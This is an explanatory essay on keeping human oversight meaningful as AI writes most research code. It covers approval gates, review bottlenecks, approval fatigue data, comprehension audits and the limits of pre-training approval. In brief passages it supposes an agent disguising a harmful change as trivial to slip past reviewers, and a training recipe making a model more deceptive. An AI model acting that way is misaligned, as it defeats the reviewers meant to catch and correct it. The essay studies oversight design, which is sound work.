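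The threshold combines three capacities. Verification is the ability to find faults in an AI's output, even when it reads well. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result under time pressure and without an AI's summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when the work should stop because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so an approver who excels at finding bugs but never notices missing evidence falls below the threshold. She doesn't need to be able to do all the work by hand. Lin and colleagues would accept a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language's syntax if she can still reason about how the program might fail and which conditions it must always satisfy.

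To measure this, an institution would specify what the person has to understand, then test her periodically without AI assistance. For software engineers, the suggested tests include diagnosing planted bugs, explaining the reasons for an extension to a program before writing it, and tracing the causes of a past incident. In AI research, examiners could let some test questions leak into a small model's training data and ask the approver why its score went up. The manager who approves whenever scores rise would probably do poorly. If someone falls below the threshold, the institution can redesign the work to involve her more, add a second reviewer, give the AI less autonomy, or move the responsibility to people who can carry it.

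Lin and colleagues give no numerical pass mark and haven't tried the tests on anyone. Setting a pass mark would take a lot of testing. If an approver finds 14 of 20 planted faults, her measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 88%. Examiners can also plant only the faults they have thought of.

The paper also claims that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of declining steadily, because AI assistance hides the loss of understanding until an anomaly makes someone need it. This explains well why people would notice the loss late, but the paper has no measurements of a sudden collapse. If understanding declines smoothly, the cut-off is a convention, like the pass mark in a driving test, but it would still be worth having.

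Barrett and colleagues would instead test a person's understanding of one decision. The decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims to understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence of the five abilities. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. That list may be the most useful part, because anyone approving a frontier model ought to have one. The team devised tests for an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots, but nobody has taken them. Neither paper shows that people who pass such tests make better decisions.

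### Four conditions for a binding gate

A gate is binding when every step reaches it, the approver can tell acceptable steps from unacceptable ones and is free to refuse, and the developer carries out a refusal. Even an approver with perfect understanding can't make a gate binding alone. For example, a company's rules might require a board of five to approve every large training run, but the requirement isn't binding if the company can go ahead after the board refuses.

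Even if the board is expert, independent and obeyed, it can still miss a run that an engineer has registered as the continuation of an old one. In that case, the only requirement that has failed is that every step reach the gate.

Even if the board reviews every run, its members may approve one they would have refused had they known its safety tests were faulty. They are free to say no, and the company would obey, but the members can't tell that anything is wrong.

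Reviewers may also see a fault in a run and approve it anyway because they aren't free to refuse. Suppose the chief executive, who appoints them, has promised investors a new model by spring, and the last reviewer who objected lost her seat.

Finally, the board might refuse and the run might start anyway, because the job scheduler doesn't check for approval and everyone assumed someone else had cancelled the run.

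In practice each condition holds to some degree, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose 95% of unacceptable steps reach the gate, the approver recognises 80% of those, she refuses 90% of the ones she recognises, and the company carries out 95% of her refusals. The gate then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 65%, of unacceptable steps. If AI takes over the research and she recognises only 20% of the unacceptable steps that reach her, the gate stops about 16%, even though the company's procedures have not changed. Perfecting the other three conditions would raise that only to 20%.

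The approver's record might not reveal the decline. If 95 of every 100 steps are acceptable, someone who approves everything is right 95% of the time. Only her decisions on bad steps show whether she can recognise them, which is a good reason to add some deliberately as tests.

These conditions overlap with an earlier account of human oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that this includes the possible interventions and their consequences. This knowledge corresponds to being able to tell steps apart, while causal power requires that a refusal has an effect. Fitting intentions go beyond the freedom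 to refuse, since a board member with a fortune in company shares may be free to refuse a run but never want to. But these four conditions describe a person, and even an ideal overseer can't judge a training run that she hasn't been shown.

An approver can tell whether a change is acceptable without understanding it when a reliable bounded check exists, as with the faster program. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that approving AI-written output "without comprehension is meaningless". Their claim is much closer to the truth for a new training recipe, whose worst effects may be ones nobody thought to test for.

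### What approval is worth without understanding

Requiring a signature may do some good even when the approver can't judge the change. The wait gives other people time to find a problem. The company also has a named person who is responsible, a record of what it permitted, and an established point at which someone can stop the work.

The delay is worth having only if somebody uses it to test the model. An independent team that spends two weeks trying to break the model may well find a serious flaw, but nobody will find one while the approval request sits in an executive's inbox.

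Some experimental evidence supports naming a responsible person. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But more checking helps only if the person can recognise what she is looking for. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which someone takes the blame for a system she could not understand or control. Responsibility may also feel less real to people without a genuine choice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, found that overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. Lin and colleagues conclude that responsibility should be proportional to a person's ability to verify and intervene, and that those who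 design an impossible role should answer for it.

If a flaw appears in March, investigators can use the approval record to look up which changes went in during January and undo them, provided the company kept the old versions. The record is much more useful if it includes the evidence the approver saw, and not just a signature and date, because investigators can then check whether an AI-written summary was misleading.

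The strongest part of this defence is that a gate gives the company an established way to stop a run. A warning may come from an engineer, an outside tester or an accident at another developer. Someone whose refusal halts the run can act on that warning the same day, even if she doesn't understand the change herself. A company without a gate would first have to agree on who had the authority to stop the run, while the run continued.

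An approval gate is better than no gate even if the approvers don't understand the changes they approve, as long as nobody overestimates the protection it gives. It can't stop a bad change that looks good to everyone, and there may be more such changes the faster AI takes over the research. If a regulator or chief executive drops other safeguards because "a human approved it", the gate could make a bad outcome more likely.

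## When AI produces more changes than people can read

If changes arrive faster than people can review them, reviewers who could understand any single change still won't have time to understand them all. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow.

### Eight changes for every review

Suppose a developer has 50 reviewers, and each can carefully review ten changes in an eight-hour day. Together they can review 500 changes a day, but the developer's engineers and AI agents produce 4,000.

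If every change has to wait for a careful review, the queue grows by 3,500 a day. After 20 working days it holds 70,000 changes, and a new one would wait 140 working days, by which time the code around it would have changed completely. If the developer accepts changes when nobody is free to read them, 87.5% are accepted unread. If the developer requires a person to look at every change, reviewers have six minutes for each.

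Suppose also that 40 of the 4,000 changes are harmful, and that a careful review catches 80% of harmful changes. Carefully reviewing a random eighth of the changes would then catch four harmful ones a day. Skimming everything would catch more only if a six-minute skim caught more than 10% of harmful changes. It might do so when the faults are obvious, but the main reason for careful review is to catch subtle ones.

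The developer could instead produce only 500 changes a day. A gate that really required careful review of each change would impose that limit, cutting output by seven eighths. Hiring another 350 reviewers would close the gap only until output grew again, and output can grow faster than any company can add expert reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the code-hosting site GitHub handled about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

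Delays also build up before reviewers reach their limit, because changes arrive in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, a change takes an average of s/(1 − ρ) from submission to the end of its review, where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the fraction of her time she spends reviewing. With 48-minute reviews, the average is 96 minutes when she is busy half the time, eight hours at 90%, and 80 hours, or two working weeks, at 99%. Engineers therefore have a reason to skip review well before changes arrive faster than reviewers can review them.

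### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is accepted, or merged, into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

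The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

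The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people could carefully read only a fixed amount and approved the rest without doing so. The wait for careful review also grew. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company recovered only because more changes bypassed human review.

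Surprisingly little seems to have gone wrong at the company, even though the share of changes that got a written comment fell by nearly half. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. AI-written pull requests were followed by a bug fix from the same author within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than others, but also by a new feature 4.8 points more often, apparently because the developers submitting them were just busier. Anyone who expects quality to collapse when people stop reading changes has to explain these results.

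One explanation is that the old reviews didn't catch many faults, or that the automated reviewers caught about as many. Another is that the measures are too coarse. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their data leave out undetected defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall, and the data can't show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

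These results are reassuring about ordinary business software, but less so about AI research, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it. When a billing page breaks, customers complain within hours. If a data filter makes a model slightly more willing to deceive people, the fault may go unnoticed until the model is in use, and perhaps even after that.

### Fewer comments per line

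The closest public evidence on AI research itself is in the later part of the paper by Bodkin and colleagues, who analysed pull requests in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Between these periods, the code submitted by the median regular contributor rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700.

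Excluding accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, people reviewed close to 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes with no sign of AI use and to 36% for changes with such signs. The first group also contains some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace.

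The drop is less alarming when split into its two causes. The paper's monthly counts imply that reviewers left about 1.4 comments on each pull request they reviewed in early 2024, and about 1.1 in June 2026, whether or not AI use was visible. That is a fall of about a quarter. The rest of the decline comes from larger pull requests, which grew from an average of about 370 changed lines to 600 without visible AI use and 770 with it. Some of those lines are in automatically generated files that nobody needs to read. Still, reviewers now make slightly fewer comments on far more code, as one would expect if each pull request gets the same amount of attention regardless of its length.

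Accounts that submit in bulk are a greater concern. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, their share of all merged pull requests tripled to 15%. In projects that were active throughout, the review rate fell less, to around 40%. The researchers chose the accounts by volume and did not check how much of their work AI had written.

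Other studies of open-source projects have conflicting findings on whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code got these pull requests through faster and with less scrutiny than even the project's core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

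These findings are easier to reconcile if the problem is the volume of changes. Reviewers may examine AI-written changes at least as closely as human-written ones, and still give both less attention than they would have two years earlier. A rule that singled out AI-written code for review would do little about this decline.

### What researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic describe

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures on how much of their code people review, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how much work there is to check. Until June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If a researcher needed an hour to check each day of agent work, she would already spend about three hours a day checking. At eight agent days per human day, checking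 would take up her entire eight-hour workday.

Some researchers have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam thinks human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, read what another copy produced. He thought people had still been reading the code only about one model generation earlier.

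The published remarks from Anthropic's staff are more about writing code and keeping track of it. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". The post describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's code, so review was still officially part of the job, at least in June 2026. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

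These remarks by a few individuals don't show how common the habit is. But Selsam and roon had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little of their employer's code people read.

### Why people approve too readily

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly, since most of the commands are probably safe.

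In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

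Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, which now uses an automated check for most of these decisions. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so they may have been less careful than on their own computers. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

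The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or depend more on taste. But people probably also think harder when a request is rare and covers a whole piece of work. If so, approvers would exercise more judgement at a gate that required a few large decisions than at one that required hundreds of small ones.

Psychologists were studying this kind of behaviour long before coding agents existed. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines automation bias as the errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it. People miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Developers who trust code because it passes its unit tests make much the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly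 Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aided students' response rates were far lower than those of students who had only the instruments.

Making people accountable may not fix this. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who feel more accountable also check more. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, it made no significant difference to their performance. The pilots who checked more were those who already felt accountable, and the researchers found this only in an after-the-fact analysis. Putting a manager's name on an approval may therefore not make her feel responsible for it.

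Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator who takes over an industrial process from a failing automatic system must be able to control it by hand and work out what has gone wrong, but people lose skills they don't use. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) also quotes her point that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Programmers who no longer write simple functions get less of the practice that taught them to spot subtle faults in complicated ones.

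Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this in randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI in these experiments impaired the developers' ability to understand concepts, read code and debug, and on average didn't save them a significant amount of time. Reviewers need all of those abilities. The developers were learning something new, so experienced engineers may keep their abilities for years, but the engineers who will eventually replace them are learning with AI now.

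The number of careful reviews people can do in a day, 500 in the example above, can therefore change. As AI takes over more of the writing, people may become slower or worse at reviewing while the number of changes grows.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Keeping an approval rule after reviewers have fallen behind may do harm, as the policy scholar Ben Green's work on government algorithms suggests. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines rules that let public agencies use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person oversees them. Green argues that such oversight doesn't protect people from the algorithms' errors and biases, and that requiring it can make matters worse. Because a person is nominally in charge, officials feel safe adopting an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected. The policy then lets an agency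 use a flawed system and avoid accountability for the harm.

A frontier developer could likewise cite its approval gate as a reason to let its agents do more. A regulator would then need to ask how long each approval takes, how many changes each person approves in a day, and how often anyone rejects one.

The comparison is imperfect because Green writes about officials who oversee decisions about people, often with no quick way to find out whether a decision was right. Engineers reviewing code are specialists, and they can run the code to check it. Green's argument also depends on the finding that overseers fail at the task, which a developer can test for its own reviewers by planting faults and counting how many they find. If the reviewers find most of the faults at their normal working pace, his objection is much weaker for that developer. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind,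 and the testers did very poorly.

### Reviewing less without losing the gate

Most engineers would reply that people never needed to read every change. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, a post on a software engineer's blog, argues that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", meaning how much damage it could do. If the developer in the example could sort the changes so that half of the 40 harmful ones were among the 500 that people read, reviewers would catch 16 a day instead of four.

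Sorting changes by importance would be a large improvement for no extra reviewing, and any sensible approval gate should include some of it. But the sorting has to happen before anyone has read the changes. This is fairly easy in a shop's software, where payment code clearly matters more than the colour of a button. In AI research, the change that matters may be a single number in a long configuration file. If an AI system does the sorting, people will never see the important changes it mistakenly screens out, and an agent trying to get a change past the reviewers would only have to make it look trivial.

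Random sampling avoids that weakness because nobody can predict which changes the reviewers will pick. If they read an eighth of all changes and catch 80% of the faults in those, they have a 10% chance of catching any one harmful change. If an agent repeats a fault in 22 changes, they have about a 90% chance of catching it at least once. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop one dangerous change but a good way to find out whether a research process has gone wrong in general, which is why auditors of researchers' understanding would also use it.

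Automatic checks can take over some of the reading. They work well for routine matters, such as whether a program still passes its tests or contains a known security flaw. To bring 4,000 changes a day down to the 500 that people can read, these checks would have to settle 87.5% of changes without human help. At 32,000 changes a day, they would have to settle 98.4%. Few developers could reach such figures with routine checks alone, so most would come to rely on AI reviewers, which people would need some reason to trust. Anthropic calculated that an automated review by Claude of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Engineers had missed those bugs in their own reviews, so the automated review would be a useful addition, but it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs.

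A developer can combine all of these approaches. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. Tracking unread code takes little effort and would be especially useful to anyone approving a training run, because it would show them which parts of the run nobody had read.

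Approving only large steps would spare her the many small requests, but it wouldn't reduce the reading each decision requires. In the example, a training run that combines 20 working days of changes contains 80,000 changes, of which the 50 reviewers will have read 10,000. For people to read the rest before she decides, the developer would have to delay the run for another 140 working days and make no new changes during that time.

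## Auditing whether the responsible people understand the change

Nobody can read 80,000 changes before approving a training run, but a developer can check whether the people responsible for those changes understand them. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, auditors sample pieces of research and question the people responsible for each. If those people can't explain their work, the developer has to stop using it until they can.

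Earlier proposals for AI audits don't test whether the responsible people understand a change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders spend months examining a developer's systems, risk management and security. The auditors could interview staff, but only to learn how the company's processes work in practice.

### Choosing what to audit

The unit of audit is a contribution, which could be a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or a finished experiment with its conclusions. Whoever approves the next step may not have directed the contribution. If a board authorises a training run because it trusts a team's report, the audit would probably examine only the team. To test the board's understanding as well, the developer would have to include board members in the audit.

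Auditors need specialist knowledge, and they start by learning the company's systems and methods as a new employee would. They then follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases. They have a fixed number of audits and use some on randomly chosen contributions, so that the results can reveal trends, and the rest on work that is important, novel or showing warning signs. These signs include vague instructions to agents, little time spent inspecting their output, inaccurate documentation, and thin code review of the kind found in open-source projects. Checking for most of these signs requires access to the staff's conversations with agents, and nobody has tested whether the signs predict poor understanding.

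The auditors prepare without telling the team. They can close the case with a short report if the records already show that people understood the work, or if the risk is low. They can't do this with a contribution chosen at random, because dropping cases that looked fine would bias the sample.

### The oral examination

The company learns of the audit only when the auditors are ready to hold a meeting. It proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the record of who did what and can call in others. The meeting has to take place before the team has time to learn what it didn't already understand, but Bodkin and colleagues don't specify the number of days. If the company misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold, as if it had failed the audit, until the meeting takes place.

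The examination resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but they must answer from their own knowledge. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. The team is examined as a group, so only one member needs to be able to answer each question.

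Suppose agents wrote most of a new recipe for the reinforcement learning stage. It adds AI-written programming problems, removes those with faulty tests and changes how fast the model learns. The agents ran 140 small experiments, and the final version reached the old score with 8% less compute. An auditor might ask the three people who directed the work questions like these.

| Area | Required depth | Possible questions |
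|---|---|---|
| Design | Deep understanding | Why did you add these problems? What other mixes of data did you consider? |
| Behaviour of the code | Deep understanding | What happens to a problem if its tests crash? What did the agents build that you hadn't asked for? |
| Process | Deep understanding | Who chose the 140 experiments? Why did you abandon the approaches you abandoned? |
| Key findings | Good familiarity | How did you arrive at 8%? How much did the figure vary between runs? |
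| Analysis of results | Good familiarity | Which results looked odd, and what did you do about them? |

An auditor might also ask why the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, now falls twice as fast. "We tried five schedules and this one did best in every repeat" would probably be an acceptable answer, since people have long chosen such settings by trial and error, but "The agent picked it" would not, even if the agent had run the same trials.

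The auditor's follow-up questions matter most. Bodkin and colleagues had Claude draft two fictional cases, which they then edited. In the first, a team has built a program, about 70% of it written by agents, that tries out many training settings and passes the best resulting model on to other teams. The team lead describes the design well. When asked about runs that stop early, he says the program leaves them out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where it does this. The program in fact fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could come out on top. The lead doesn't know whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed all its code changes.

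### Grades, pauses and appeals

A team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap that is in a less critical part or arose because a key person left. For an important system, two months would be reasonable for the remaining staff to relearn a departed expert's work. A team fails if it has a single critical gap or a general pattern of weak answers.

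After a team fails an audit, it stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, including internal use. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the auditors then check that the team understands what it had missed. If a unit fails repeatedly, or a failure affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. It is unclear whether another team would have to stop a training run that already uses the recipe that led to the failure. A developer would need to settle that in advance, because stopping a large run is expensive, and finishing it produces a model that depends on a recipe its developers didn't adequately understand.

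The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. It can then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new meeting would give the team more time to study. The auditors monitor compliance, but the company's own research leaders have to enforce the restrictions, so a failed audit binds the company only as far as those leaders allow.

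The second fictional case shows how narrow the test is. An engineer notices a six-point swing on one benchmark, reruns the tests, gets normal results and sends off the evaluation report for a planned release. He can list three possible causes of the swing, but he can't justify ignoring the first run. He passes because he understands what he did and what remains unresolved, and the auditors only recommend more rigour. Bodkin and colleagues argue that failing people for errors of judgement would encourage them to hide problems. That is sensible, but it means a team can pass while the evidence for its release is weak, so someone still has to decide whether the change itself is acceptable.

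### How many audits it takes

If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, n contributions chosen at random all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To find at least one failure with probability q, auditors need at least ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) audits, where p is the chance that any one audit finds a failure. With p at 25% and q at 99%, this is 4.605 / 0.2877, or 16.01, which rounds up to 17 audits. With p at 5%, it is 4.605 / 0.0513, or 89.8, which rounds up to 90. Lowering q to 90% would roughly halve both numbers, to 9 and 45.

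These figures assume that failures are independent, which is close to true if auditors draw each contribution at random from everything the company produces. But learning a team's work takes time, so auditors will be tempted to examine several contributions from the same team. Suppose a quarter of the teams would fail every audit and the others would pass every one. If the auditors spread their 17 audits over only four teams, they learn no more than they would from four audits, and the chance of finding a failure drops from 99% to about 68%. Teams also hear about each other's audits. Once one team has failed, others may start studying, and later audits then no longer measure how well people understood the work before they prepared.

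The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of the teams that should fail, p is effectively 15% instead of 25%, and 17 audits have a 94% chance of finding at least one.

As with sampling code changes, random audits can find failures and still miss the dangerous one. If a developer produces 200 contributions in a quarter and 50 would fail, 17 random audits will find about four of the 50. The audits have an 8.5% chance of including any particular contribution, such as the one that makes the next model dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues accept this because their main concern is a general loss of understanding across a company, and four failures out of 17 are enough to detect that. To catch a single bad change, auditors would have to rely on the untested warning signs.

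Even if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence, or 32 of the 200 contributions. And if only 5% of contributions would fail, there is still a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many failures in a quarter count as a general problem.

### Whether people understand what AI built for them

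Experiments suggest that people understand AI-written work less well than their own, but that some people who work with AI could still pass an audit. If either were false, the audits would be pointless.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants did modestly better on the program they had written themselves, finding 11% more errors and finishing 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

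The gap was larger with a coding agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, while others had a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The agent's users built more accurate games but scored over 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them each edit and summarised its work. How well a game worked barely predicted how well its maker understood it, which supports testing people's understanding separately from the quality of what they build.

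More encouragingly, students who used the agent did not do clearly worse when Balepur and colleagues showed them a piece of their code and asked what would happen if it changed in a particular way. Answering that question is arguably closer to what an approver needs to do than remembering which functions a program contains. An audit that tested recall would fail some people who could reason well with the code in front of them, so it is good that teams may display their work.

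How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the randomised trial with a new programming library, the group with AI averaged 50% on the final quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on debugging questions. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised study of 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. People chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may have asked for explanations more often.

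If this pattern holds for AI research, two teams could delegate the same share of their code, and one could pass an oral examination while the other failed. A cap on the share of AI-written code would not distinguish between them. But most of these participants were students doing small tasks, and in the first two experiments they didn't know a test was coming. Researchers who know they may be audited could pay more attention, and audits are partly meant to encourage that.

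### Cramming, cost and the lack of a trial

A team could cram for the audit by studying its own code in the days before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work to expose cramming. They also want to protect individuals from discipline, so that people have less reason to pretend they understand. They would still have some reason to, because a failed audit can delay a product and everyone in the company will know whose audit caused the delay. As AI gets better at explaining code, teams will be able to cram faster, so auditors will have to give less notice.

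Cramming would do some good, since the team would at least come to understand that contribution. It would be worse if teams routinely had an AI prepare answers for every contribution and learned those. Lin and colleagues warn that checks on understanding become a ritual when an organisation rewards speed, because people then try to satisfy the requirement with the least effort. They recommend using such checks selectively and tying the questions to the particular work, and the audits do both.

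Running the audits would take relatively little work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. It would take two full-time auditors around 1,000 hours in total and the developer's staff about 150, apart from onboarding and setting up access. At the same rate, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight auditors and some 600 hours of staff time, which a frontier developer could easily manage. Finding eight people with the right expertise and no ties to the company would be harder. Staff would also have to spend time understanding work they now leave to agents, which the pilot doesn't count and which would take more time than the audits themselves. That could cancel much of the speed a company gained by automating its research.

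Bodkin and colleagues name the lack of real-world experience as a limitation and call their grading criteria immature. If the pilot found no gaps, the results wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect that they didn't. One of the pilot's criteria for success is that two auditors agree at least 90% of the time on whether a team has minor gaps in an area. If each auditor reported gaps in a random 5% of areas, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. A better test would include some teams known to understand the work poorly, such as people assigned to present a contribution they had only read about.

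No frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted comprehension audits or agreed to a pilot. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have much of the access that auditors need, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

### Reactor operators and pilots

Other industries already require people to demonstrate understanding before doing certain work. In the United States, operators of a commercial nuclear reactor need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To get it, they must pass a written examination and an operating test that includes a simulator, and they must keep passing tests to retain it. Pilots answer an examiner's questions on the ground before demonstrating their skills in flight. Bodkin and colleagues cite both as precedents for reporting on what people understand, but point out that these examinations concern engineered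 systems whose theory is well understood.

An examiner can ask a reactor operator what happens to the power if the coolant gets colder, check the answer against known physics, and then stage the same fault on a simulator to see what the operator does. The nearest equivalent for a training recipe is a small trial model, but the full-sized model may behave differently. Reactors and aircraft also change little for years, so one examination stays relevant for a long time. A licence to approve training recipes might be out of date within months, which is a good reason to examine people on particular contributions instead.

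The comparison holds up better for the parts of an audit that concern code and process. If auditors ask what a filter does with a crashed test, they can check the team's answer by running the program. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, grades explanations in a similar way. It compares what developers say about a solution with the code they committed, and separately assesses whether they can give a coherent account of how they worked. An audit needs to assess the two separately as well, because a team can describe its process fluently and still be wrong about the result.

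There is no such answer key for the effect of a change on the model. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software, and that "you're sort of growing it". Bodkin and colleagues therefore don't ask teams to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. So the team with the new recipe could pass by answering every question about its filter, code and 140 experiments, without knowing that the recipe will make the model more willing to deceive people.

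## When no human can predict what an approved change will do

Even with a year to read every line of that recipe's code and repeat all 140 experiments, the team behind it couldn't tell from the recipe whether it would make a full-sized model more deceptive, because a recipe specifies how training should adjust billions of numbers, not what those numbers will be. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares the problem to neuroscience, where researchers can study individual mechanisms in the brain without being able to explain how the whole produces intelligence.

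This leads to an argument against relying on approval before training. Approval is useful only to the extent that the approver can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, and for training changes that requires testing the model afterwards. Even those tests cover only part of what matters, so people who approve training changes in advance filter out few of the harmful ones. Bodkin and colleagues worry about people approving changes they don't understand, but on this argument even someone who fully understood a training recipe could approve a dangerous one.

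### How missed changes add up

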